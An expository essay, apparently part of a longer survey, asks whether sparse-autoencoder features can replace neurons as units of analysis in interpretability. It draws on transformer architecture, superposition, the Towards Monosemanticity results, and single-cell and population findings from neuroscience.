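# Whether learned features can serve as units of analysis in place of neurons

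## What are neurons, features and sparse dictionaries?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long calculation that depends on millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs are good. Nobody writes the parameters by hand, so there is no record of what each part of the calculation is for. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, where the parameters correspond to the binary file.

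To analyze a neural network, researchers have to decide what to treat as its parts, and they have mostly chosen one of two units. The older is the neuron, which is part of the network's design. The newer is the learned feature, which a second network extracts from the trained network's internal activity. Many researchers have moved from neurons to learned features, and judging that move requires knowing how both arise.

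### The MLP layer and the residual stream

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each token, it keeps a running vector called the residual stream, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream through one matrix and adds its result back through another, so the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added.

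Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information from one token to another. MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron") work on each token separately, in three steps. The layer multiplies the residual stream vector r by a matrix W and adds a bias b, which gives one number per hidden unit. It then applies a nonlinear function to each of those numbers on its own. The simplest such function, the ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Finally the layer multiplies the result by a second matrix V and adds the product to the stream:

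h = ReLU(W r + b)

r_new = r + V h

A neuron is one entry of h, and its activation is the value of that entry on a given token. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream therefore carries messages from 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions to equally many neurons in later layers. The outputs of all these neurons have to share the stream's dimensions.

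The model's computation depends on the choice of axes for h, but not for r. Suppose someone rotates the residual stream, so that each coordinate becomes a mixture of the old ones, and adjusts every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match. The model still computes the same function, although the first coordinate of the residual stream now carries something different. There is therefore no reason to expect that coordinate to mean anything in particular. Mixing the neurons in this way would change the function, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. For example, suppose two hidden units have the values 1 and −1 before the ReLU, and 1 and 0 after it. If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, the values become 1.41 and 0, the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0.

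*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes training more likely to align meaningful quantities with single neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. Without one, it makes little sense to ask whether a single coordinate is interpretable.

Real residual streams break the rule slightly. Tim Dettmers had found that a few of their coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found such outliers in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters. They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed just as well, and the outliers disappeared from the stream. The suspected cause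 is Adam, a training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each parameter. The outliers therefore look like a side effect of training and a poor reason to treat stream coordinates in general as units.

### Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

Neurons are the natural first candidate for a unit of analysis, and some of them respond to a single recognizable thing. The vision model InceptionV1, for example, has neurons that detect curves. But it also has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. When such a neuron is active, we learn little about what the network has detected.

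The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which work from 2026 disputes. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the directions overlap because there are too many for all of them to be perpendicular. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.

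A case small enough to check by hand has three features in two dimensions. Place their directions 120 degrees apart:

d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−0.5, 0.866), d3 = (−0.5, −0.866)

To store the features, multiply each direction by the strength of its feature and add up the results. To read a feature back, take the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction, then apply a ReLU. The dot product of any direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. With every active feature at strength 1, this happens:

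| Active features | Stored vector | Dot products with d1, d2, d3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered exactly, because the ReLU removes the spurious negative values on the other two. If two features are active, each is recovered at half strength, and if all three are active, they cancel out.

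The scheme is therefore useful only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. If each of the three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then at least one is active on about 3% of inputs, and two or more are active on only 0.03%. So the reading is wrong on about 1% of the inputs where at least one feature is active.

The example also produces polysemantic units. If we treat the two axes as units, the first increases with feature 1 and decreases with features 2 and 3, while the second increases with feature 2 and decreases with feature 3. Neither unit tracks a single feature, although each of the three directions corresponds to one.

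Elhage and colleagues tested whether a trained network would find such an arrangement, using toy models that squeeze a list of synthetic features into fewer dimensions and then try to rebuild the list. They split the error into a part from features that the model fails to represent and a part from interference between features whose directions overlap. In a linear model, interference adds the square of each dot product to the error, whatever its sign. For three equally important features in two dimensions, the triangle then has an error of 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, whereas two perpendicular features and one missing feature give an error of 1. Shortening the three directions lowers the triangle's error to 1 at best, so the linear model gains nothing by squeezing in the third feature. With a ReLU at the output, negative interference adds no error as long as one feature is active at a time, so the triangle's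 error falls to zero.

Elhage and colleagues got results consistent with the algebra when they trained a model to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the model kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. This shows that superposition can arise from ordinary training. But the researchers had built the features into the data, and they say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

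If it does carry over, the overlap affects the connections between features as well as the readings. A later layer that picks up feature 1 in the triangle also picks up −0.5 of feature 2, even if that connection serves no purpose. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider such by-products a central problem in describing how a model works in general, not just on one example.

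Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemanticity. A network with fewer features than neurons could still represent them along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues describe another case, in which a model has one neuron, either on or off, and four mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss even without superposition. The same team trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. That result persuaded them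 to stop trying to build networks whose neurons each represent one feature and instead look for features in ordinary networks after training.

### Sparse autoencoders

The tool they settled on is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a second network with one hidden layer, much wider than its input, that learns to rebuild the first network's activations out of a few active units. Write x for the vector of activations at one place in the model, on one token. The encoder turns x into a long list of feature activations z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂:

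z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here E is the encoder matrix, b and c are biases, and each dⱼ is a decoder direction, the fixed vector that feature j contributes when it is active. The m directions together are the dictionary. Training adjusts E, b, c and the directions to make the following loss small, on average over billions of activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

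The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds x. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by the constant λ. In the triangle, the three directions add up to zero, so the strengths (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 2) all rebuild the same vector, (1, 0), and the first term is the same for all three. Their penalties are λ, 4λ and 7λ, so the loss is lowest for (1, 0, 0), which has only one active feature.

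Bricken and colleagues avoided stronger statistical methods for this problem because those methods might recover features that the network itself cannot access. In the second row of the table, for example, a little algebra recovers the true strengths, 1 and 1, from the readings 0.5 and 0.5, but the network's next layer cannot do this algebra in a single step. An SAE encoder has nearly the same form as an MLP layer, so it can recover roughly what such a layer could.

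An SAE's dictionary size, m, is the number of features it can use, and its L0 is the average number of features active on one token. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B, with L0 between 80 and 320. Both sizes are 32 times the dimension of the model's residual stream. Even at an L0 of 320, fewer than one feature in 200 is active on a given token, on average. Several newer designs drop the sparsity penalty and control the number of active features directly, such as by keeping only the k largest activations.

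An SAE breaks down the activations at one place in a model. A transcoder has the same sparse hidden layer, but it learns to predict a layer's output from that layer's input, so it gives a sparse approximation of the layer's computation.

The word "feature" has so far meant two things. A learned feature is one unit of a trained dictionary, with its activation and its decoder direction. It exists as soon as training ends, and anyone can inspect it. An underlying feature is a variable that the network itself represents and uses, if there is such a thing. Korznikov and colleagues use one symbol for the directions in the network and another for the SAE's estimates of them. The premise behind SAEs is that good reconstruction and sparsity together will make the estimates match the network's directions. The loss doesn't measure whether they match, because it doesn't include the underlying features,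 and two training runs can produce different dictionaries.

Underlying features are also hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature, but this would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". They also considered counting only properties that humans can understand, but this would exclude properties that a network learns before people discover them. They settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledged that this is slightly circular. The definition is odd for a paper about why neurons fail as units, because it makes a feature a neuron in a larger, hypothetical network. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

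### Why researchers moved from neurons to features

*Towards Monosemanticity* made the case for learned features by comparing them with neurons. It studied a very small language model, a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens of text. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion vectors of neuron activations, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one run with 4,096 features most closely. They set aside 168 of these features that never became active and 292 that almost never did.

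Adam Jermyn, a co-author, then scored a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. For each unit he formed a hypothesis about what it responded to, and gave a total of up to 14 points for his confidence in the hypothesis, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the inputs that activated the unit and the output tokens that the unit made more likely. The examples came from the whole range of activation, because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to only one thing if one sees only their strongest examples. Jermyn scored 412 slices of this range, from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis.

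The gap is very large, and blinding guards against the most obvious form of bias. But the result still rests on one judge from the team that built the method, and on a one-layer model whose neurons may not resemble those of a large one. Features also did better in a larger automated test. Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit, then used the explanation to judge which output tokens the unit should promote. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

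In a second automated test, Claude predicted a unit's activations from its explanation. This test also favoured features over neurons, but a control weakens that evidence. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights, which destroys whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Its features got a higher median score than those of the real model. Many of them responded to only one particular token, which made their activations easy to explain and predict. On the output-token test, the shuffled model scored no better than chance. Easily explained activations are therefore weak evidence on their own, and effects on the output count for more.

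One learned feature responded mainly to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which its activation was above 5. When the researchers ablated the feature by subtracting its contribution from the neurons' activations, the model got worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens. No single neuron came close to matching the feature, so someone who looked only at individual neurons would have missed it. The neuron whose activity followed the feature's most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and the feature's direction had a weight of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons.

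The dictionary as a whole did less well than its best features. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the MLP layer's benefit to its predictions. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%. The researchers warn against reading much into such percentages, since a long tail of rare features may account for the rest.

The Arabic feature also shows that a unit of analysis may serve two purposes. Researchers can use it to describe what the network is representing when the unit is active, and they can change it to produce a predictable effect. Bricken and colleagues ask for both, and ask that the description match the effect, but the two can differ. A unit could follow Arabic text faithfully while no later part of the network uses it, in which case changing it would do nothing. Conversely, adding some vector to the activations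 might reliably make a model write Arabic even though the model never produces that vector on its own when it reads Arabic.

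## What did recording from single neurons let neuroscientists establish?

Neuroscientists have also wanted a unit that they could both describe and change, but describing and changing it took different experiments. They can learn what a biological neuron responds to by placing a fine electrode beside it and recording its spikes, the brief electrical pulses it sends to other cells, while an animal looks at pictures or performs a task. To find out what the cell's activity does, they have to change it by stimulating, silencing or destroying tissue, and for a long time they could rarely do that to one cell at a time. So the best-known findings about single cells describe their responses, while most of the causal evidence concerns groups of cells.

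### What single cells respond to

In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from the visual cortex of cats, but the cells did not respond when the researchers showed the animals spots of light and dark. After several hours with one cell, they slid a glass slide with a black dot into their instrument and the cell "went off like a machine gun", in Hubel's later words, which *The life of the cortical column* quotes. The edge of the slide, not the dot, had triggered the cell by casting a thin moving shadow on the retina. The cell responded to lines at the angle of that shadow.

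Hubel and Wiesel then projected light and dark bars onto a screen in front of the animal, varying their position and angle. They recorded from cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of cortex to receive signals from the eyes. According to *Beyond Rehabilitation of Acuity, Ocular Alignment, and Binocularity in Infantile Strabismus*, most cells there respond to only one small region of the visual field, called the cell's receptive field, and respond most strongly to bars at a particular orientation.

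Later recordings revealed cells that responded to much more complex stimuli. By the early 1970s Charles Gross and colleagues had found cells in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of visual processing, that responded most strongly to shapes such as hands and faces. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, and found cells, now called concept cells, that responded to one particular person or landmark. One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name.

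Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, count such discoveries as successes of the neuron doctrine, the view that one understands a nervous system by understanding the responses of its individual cells and their roles in larger circuits. They describe it as the dominant view in neuroscience for about a hundred years. In 1972 the vision scientist Horace Barlow, in *Single Units and Sensation*, applied the doctrine to perception in five claims, which he called dogmas:

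1. To understand nervous function, one has to look at interactions between cells, and not at a coarser or finer level.
2. The sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active cells as possible.
3. Experience, as well as development, matches the cells' preferred stimuli to patterns that recur in what the senses take in.
4. Perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level cells, each standing for something about as complex as what a word stands for.
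5. A high firing rate in such a cell corresponds to high certainty that its preferred stimulus is present.

Barlow's claim that few cells are active at a time anticipates later sparse coding models of vision. Users of sparse autoencoders hope to find units that closely match his list, with few active at a time and each having a meaning that fits in a word or a phrase. But they give up his first claim, that the cell is the right level to look at.

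Recordings alone don't show that the animal uses a cell's response. The findings also depend on which stimuli the experimenter thinks to try, and Hubel and Wiesel found their first effective stimulus by accident.

### Lesions and stimulation in a motion area

In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) looked for a direct link between selective cells and perception. They studied the middle temporal area (MT) of the rhesus monkey's visual cortex, where more than 90% of cells respond selectively to the direction of motion, and cells with the same preferred direction sit together in small columns.

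Five monkeys learned to watch a cloud of dots and report which of two opposite directions it was moving in by looking at one of two lights. Some of the dots moved together while the others jumped about at random. The researchers could make the task harder by having fewer dots move together. They defined a monkey's threshold as the percentage of dots that had to move together for it to answer correctly 82% of the time.

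They began by destroying a small part of MT with a toxin. This raised the threshold to between three and eight times its previous level in the half of the visual field opposite the lesion. The threshold in the other half didn't change, and neither did the monkey's ability to judge the orientation of a stationary pattern, so the deficit seemed specific to motion. But with daily practice the monkey recovered completely within a week. In another monkey the researchers destroyed all of MT on one side, and this time a deficit remained, though it was smaller than in the first week. Pathways outside MT had evidently compensated for some of the loss.

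A lesion can't show what the lost tissue contributed. MT might only have supplied a general drive to another area that did the detecting. So Newsome and colleagues also recorded from 60 cells in two monkeys during the task, with the dots matched to each cell's preferred place, speed and direction. To compare a cell's accuracy with its monkey's, they imagined an observer who sees only two spike counts on each trial, one from the cell and one from an otherwise identical cell that prefers the opposite direction. The observer picks the preferred direction of the cell that fired more. Suppose a cell fires 50 or 60 spikes, equally often, when the dots move in its preferred direction, and 40 or 55, equally often, when they move the other way. The higher count gives the right answer in three of the four pairings, so the observer would be correct 75% of the time.

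One of the real cells reached the 82% mark when 4.4% of the dots moved together, while the monkey needed 6.1%. For 76% of the cells, the cell's threshold and the monkey's were within a factor of two of each other. A single cell in MT can thus carry enough information to do the task nearly as well as the monkey, or better, but this doesn't show that the cell contributes to the monkey's decision.

The last experiment addressed that gap by stimulating the cells. On half the trials, in random order, the researchers passed a weak current of 10 microamperes through the electrode for as long as the dots were visible. Earlier work suggested that such a current directly activates cells within about 85 micrometres of the tip. The researchers chose sites where the preferred direction stayed the same over at least 150 micrometres, so that most of the activated cells would share it. If the monkey relied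 on these cells, the current should push its answers towards their preferred direction.

They tested 62 sites in three monkeys. The current had a significant effect at 30 of them, and at 29 of those 30 it pushed the answers towards the preferred direction. If pushes in either direction were equally likely, a result at least this strongly in favour of the preferred direction would occur about three times in 100 million. In one experiment the current had the same effect as making another 7.7% of the dots move in the preferred direction, and in another the equivalent was 20.1%. At two sites only 250 micrometres apart, with opposite preferred directions, the current pushed the monkey's answers in opposite directions. The current had little or no effect when the dots appeared outside the stimulated cells' receptive field.

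This experiment is a good model because the researchers could predict the effect from the recording. They knew a site's preferred direction before they switched on the current, and they could express the result in units of the stimulus. However, about half the sites showed no significant effect. Nobody knows exactly which cells the current activated, and Newsome and colleagues think it sometimes reached neighbouring columns. They also chose a display that suited MT as well as possible, and they caution that much of motion perception may depend on other areas. Finally, they stimulated a cluster of cells with a shared preference, which was possible only because such cells lie side by side in MT.

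### Stimulation of face-selective sites

Face-selective cells also lie in clusters, which let Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006), in *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, run a similar experiment on a much more complex preference. Two macaques saw a noisy picture for 54 milliseconds and reported whether it showed a face. Before stimulating a site, the researchers measured its selectivity:

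d′ = (mean response to faces − mean response to other images) / √((variance for faces + variance for other images) / 2)

If a site fires 30 spikes a second for faces and 20 for other images, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases, d′ is 1. Afraz and colleagues counted sites with a d′ above 1 as face-selective.

Stimulation made the monkeys choose "face" significantly more often at 19 of the 31 face-selective sites but at only one of the 55 others, and that one had a d′ of 0.94, just under the cutoff for selectivity. It did not shift choices away from "face" at any site. The effect was larger at more selective sites, but only when the current came at a time when inferotemporal cells would normally be carrying information about the picture. The correlation was 0.64 when the current came 50 to 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, which is when these cells give their earliest responses.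 It was 0.15 and not significant when the current came in the first 50 milliseconds, before the cells normally respond.

The effect was also much larger where the surrounding tissue was face-selective too, which again suggests that the cluster produced the effect rather than any single cell.

The label "face" turned out to be slightly inaccurate. Sebastian Moeller and colleagues stimulated face patches, regions rich in face-selective cells, in monkeys. *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects* (2017) reports that this strongly distorted the monkeys' perception of faces. It did not affect their perception of many other objects, but it did distort some, including apples, which are roughly face-shaped, and cartoon houses. Researchers could therefore predict the effect of stimulation fairly well from the cells' responses to faces, but not exactly which objects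 it would include.

### The effect of a single cell

Stimulation through an ordinary electrode activates an unknown number of cells, as Knauer and Stüttgen (2019) point out in *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks*. A finer method places a glass pipette next to one cell and stimulates only that cell. Their review describes its use in the barrel cortex of rats, which processes touch from the whiskers. The rats had learned to respond when they detected weak electrical stimulation there. When the experimenters instead made one cell fire about 14 spikes, this produced a response in about 5% of trials on average. Cells that probably inhibit others had stronger effects than cells that probably excite them. According to *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector*, stimulating single cells in the thalamus, which relays touch signals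 to the cortex, has no such effect.

The experiment is good evidence that one cell among millions can affect what a rat reports, but much weaker evidence that each cell has a specific job. The rat reported only that it had detected something. The experiment doesn't show that the cell's preferred whisker or kind of touch predicts what the rat feels, whereas the MT and face experiments did show this kind of link for clusters of cells.

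The number of cells needed for reliable detection is small too. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* (2020) describes mice that learned to report when light activated a chosen group of cells in the barrel cortex. The mice could detect the activation of about 14 cells, and their performance levelled off at about 37. The groups were arbitrary, so this result also concerns detection, not content. To look for the effect of a single cell on its surroundings, Knauer and Stüttgen stimulated 17 cells in anaesthetized rats while recording from 630 nearby units. Fifty units changed their firing rate significantly, compared with about 32 expected by chance.

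### From single cells to populations

If an animal's behaviour depends on many cells at once, the experimenter may need to analyze them together. In a population code, the joint activity of many cells carries the information. One reason to expect such codes is that a single cell's response to the same stimulus varies a good deal between presentations. Knauer and Stüttgen cite a finding that small groups of cells in the rat's touch cortex are seven times better than single cells at identifying which whisker was moved.

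Averaging has its limits, because cells that share inputs also share noise. Suppose each of n cells carries the same signal plus noise of variance σ², and the noise in any two cells has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is then

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With independent noise (ρ = 0), the variance falls towards zero as n grows. With ρ = 0.1, it never falls below a tenth of σ², so 100 cells do about as well as nine independent ones. This helps to explain how one MT cell can perform about as well as the monkey, even though the monkey can draw on many cells.

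If noise were the only issue, the single cell would remain a good unit, and a population would just be many noisy copies of it. Mixed selectivity is a bigger problem. A cell with mixed selectivity responds to combinations of things, such as a particular picture under a particular rule. Suppose an animal sees picture A or B, and has to apply rule 1 or rule 2:

| Picture and rule | Cell X | Cell Y |
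|---|---|---|
| A, rule 1 | silent | fires |
| B, rule 1 | silent | silent |
| A, rule 2 | fires | silent |
| B, rule 2 | fires | fires |

Cell X's firing depends only on the rule, while cell Y has mixed selectivity. Each cell fires equally often for A and for B, so an experimenter testing cells one at a time would conclude that neither is selective for the picture. But the two cells together identify the picture, because it is A when exactly one of them fires and B otherwise.

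Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) found something of this kind in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and following rules. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the task variables could still be read from the population's activity after the analysis excluded the cells that were individually selective for them. Black and colleagues equate mixed selectivity with polysemanticity in artificial networks. Cell Y resembles a polysemantic neuron, but it combines the variables of one task in an orderly way, whereas the things that activate a polysemantic neuron have no apparent relation.

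Findings like these led Shreya Saxena and John Cunningham (2019) to argue for a "neural population doctrine", the view that the population is the essential unit of computation in many brain areas. But in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) describe the older view, that single cells detect increasingly complex features, as still a dominant paradigm in sensory neuroscience.

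An intermediate view, between the single cell and the whole population, is that each meaningful variable has its own direction in the population's activity. Klindt and colleagues tested this first on an image classifier. They used a clustering method to find directions, then scored each unit and each direction by how similar its five most strongly activating images were to one another. The directions scored higher than the units. This result largely held when they applied the method to three sets of recordings from visual cortex. Of the neuroscience evidence here, this comes closest to the case for learned features, but it rests on an automated measure of image similarity, and nobody stimulated the directions to test their effects.

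### Where interventions mislead

Interventions can also give misleading results. Hu and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Timothy Otchy and colleagues of a brain region in the zebra finch. Briefly silencing the region disrupted the bird's singing at once, which would normally count as proof that singing depends on it. But when the researchers destroyed the region permanently, the birds sang badly for a while and then recovered. This happened because sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive signals from the region. Those circuits can work without its input once they have had time to settle, so the immediate effect exaggerates the region's own contribution.

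The recovery from small MT lesions raises the same difficulty, although the researchers attribute that recovery to other pathways taking over. In the touch system, *Coexistence of state, choice, and sensory integration coding in barrel cortex LII/III* cites earlier findings that animals can still perform touch tasks after losing the entire primary touch cortex. It also raises the concern that artificially activating cells might create a sensation that the animal reports through pathways it would never normally use for the task. In that case, the stimulation would affect what the animal reports even though its ordinary behaviour doesn't depend on those cells in the way the experiment suggests.

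Language models also compensate for ablations. Any experiment that changes a unit and records the output measures the unit's effect combined with the response of everything connected to it.

### Testing the methods on a known machine

Neuroscientists can seldom check their conclusions against the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem by applying standard neuroscience methods to a classic computer chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the chip running three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as a behaviour.

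In an experiment modeled on lesion studies, Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and checked which of three games still started. Some transistors were essential for only one game. Each performs a tiny logical step that this game happened to need and the other two did not, but a neuroscientist with the same result might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specific to *Donkey Kong*. Recording from the transistors was also misleading, because the activity of some tracked the brightness of the screen even though they had no special role in producing the picture. The methods found real structure in the data but did not recover how the chip processes information.

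This suggests that finding a system's true parts is not enough to understand it. Transistors are the true parts of a chip, with clear boundaries, and the experimenters could record and disable every one of them. The labels were still wrong, because three games are far too few behaviours to reveal what a transistor does. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) make a related point about the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped all of its neurons and the connections between them, but the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves.

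Artificial neural networks offer another check, because researchers can easily record from every unit and remove any of them. Ari Morcos and colleagues (2018) did this with image classifiers and found that how strongly a unit preferred one class of image was a poor guide to how much the network's performance suffered without it. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Alish Dipani and Apurva Ratan Murty in support of the same conclusion. Ratan Murty is also one of Hu's co-authors.

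A neuron's selectivity does not determine its importance. In the MLP layer described earlier, a neuron affects the residual stream only through its column of the matrix V. If the numbers in that column are close to zero, removing the neuron will change almost nothing, even if it responds only to dogs. Removing a neuron that is active on nearly every input may do great damage if the numbers in its column are large.

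This seems to contradict the face experiment, where more selective sites had larger effects. I think differences in what the two studies measured could explain much of the discrepancy. Afraz and colleagues added activity and tested whether it pushed responses towards one particular answer, whereas Morcos and colleagues removed units and measured how well the network performed. A unit's selectivity might predict which answer it pushes towards without predicting how much the network's performance depends on it. The title of Dipani and Ratan Murty's paper suggests a less convenient explanation, that category selectivity in the human brain and category selectivity in artificial networks are distinct phenomena. Selective units can still affect what an artificial network does. Hu and colleagues also cite David Bau and colleagues (2020), who found interpretable units in image networks and changed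 the networks' behaviour by manipulating them.

### What a unit of analysis needs

Hu and colleagues draw on this history to propose principles for inferring mechanisms from observations. They start from the premise that every such inference depends on the method of measurement. For example, researchers who use activation patching copy activations from one run of a model into another, and their results can vary with how they corrupt the input and which score they use.

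The next principle is to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. Researchers who find a selective cell should check whether the rest of the population carries the same information, and those who find a pattern across a population should check whether a few cells could explain the behaviour. They should also distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses. Analysts can decode an object's category from activity in large parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object.

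Showing that a part matters is likewise different from showing what it does, as the zebra finch example shows. Even a complete list of what the parts do does not show how they depend on one another. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on mice by Nuo Li and colleagues (2016). Before a mouse makes a planned movement, cells in a motor area on both sides of its brain show preparatory activity. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to normal. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Each side can evidently keep the plan going and restore it in the other, which no recording from a single cell would have revealed.

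The final principle is to look for what stays the same when conditions change, such as between differently trained copies of a network, and to reconsider the choice of unit if the stable pattern lies at another level. Hu and colleagues present no new experiments, and their principles concern the steps of an argument more than the properties of a good unit. But together with the experiments above, these principles suggest five requirements for a unit, and a biological neuron meets some of them simply by being a cell.

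1. The unit exists apart from the analyst's method. A biological neuron clearly meets this requirement. It has a membrane that separates it from its neighbours, whether or not anyone records from it, and two researchers with different instruments can study the same cell.

2. Researchers can find it again. Within one animal, a cell mostly meets this requirement too. It stays where it is, and the single-cell method even lets experimenters label the cell they stimulated and recover it later. But its preferences may drift over time, and in mammals a given cell has no exact counterpart in another animal. What researchers find again in the next monkey is a kind of cell in a known place, such as the direction-selective columns of MT.

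3. It responds selectively, to something that researchers can state and then test on new inputs. Being a cell guarantees nothing here. Many cells in the early visual cortex pass, and many in the prefrontal cortex do not.

4. Changing it has a specific effect, which researchers could have predicted from its responses. The *Donkey Kong* transistors show why the prediction matters: an effect can look specific only because the experimenter tried so few behaviours. Clusters in MT pass this test convincingly. For single cells, the evidence is mostly that changing them has some effect.

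5. Later stages read it in the system's ordinary operation. This is separate from the previous requirement because a stimulated unit may act through a route that the system normally leaves unused. A cell meets half of it by its anatomy, since its spikes travel to other cells. Whether those cells make use of the particular information that an experimenter can extract from the spikes is a question for experiment.

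A neuron in an MLP layer has much the same advantages. It is part of the architecture, anyone with the model's parameters can find it again, and the matrix V connects it to the residual stream. But a model trained from a different starting point may have no counterpart to it. A learned feature has fewer of these advantages, because it exists only once someone trains a dictionary. Before researchers can use it in place of a cell, they have to establish, by argument or experiment, even the properties that a cell has because of its membrane.

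## What would have to be true of a network's code for sparse features to be its units?

A learned feature also depends on a theory of how the network encodes information. Training an SAE makes sense only if the network's activations are, at least roughly, sums of a few directions from a fixed list, which the dictionary can then match. Training still produces a dictionary when this isn't true, because it can reduce the loss on any data. The theory comes from research on vision, where scientists could compare the learned units with real cells.

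### Sparse coding of natural images

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain why many cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges at a particular orientation. They treated a small patch of a photograph, I, as a weighted sum of patterns φ₁, φ₂ and so on. They then looked for the patterns and weights that give the lowest average cost over many patches:

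cost = ‖I − (a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …)‖² + λ(S(a₁/σ) + S(a₂/σ) + …)

As in the SAE's loss, one term measures the reconstruction error and the other penalizes codes that aren't sparse. The constant σ sets the scale of the weights. One of the functions they used for S was log(1 + x²). With σ = 1, the weights (1.41, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total squared size, but concentrating the activity in one weight gives a lower penalty, 1.10 for (1.41, 0) compared with 1.39 for (1, 1).

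Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, taken from ten photographs of landscapes in the American Northwest. For each patch, an iterative calculation found the best weights for the current patterns. The patterns then changed slightly to reduce the remaining error. After about 400,000 presentations, most of them looked like short, oriented edges. Principal components analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, gave patterns that spread across the whole patch and mostly did not resemble any known cell's receptive field. The sparse method also recovered the components that the researchers had used to build a set of artificial images.

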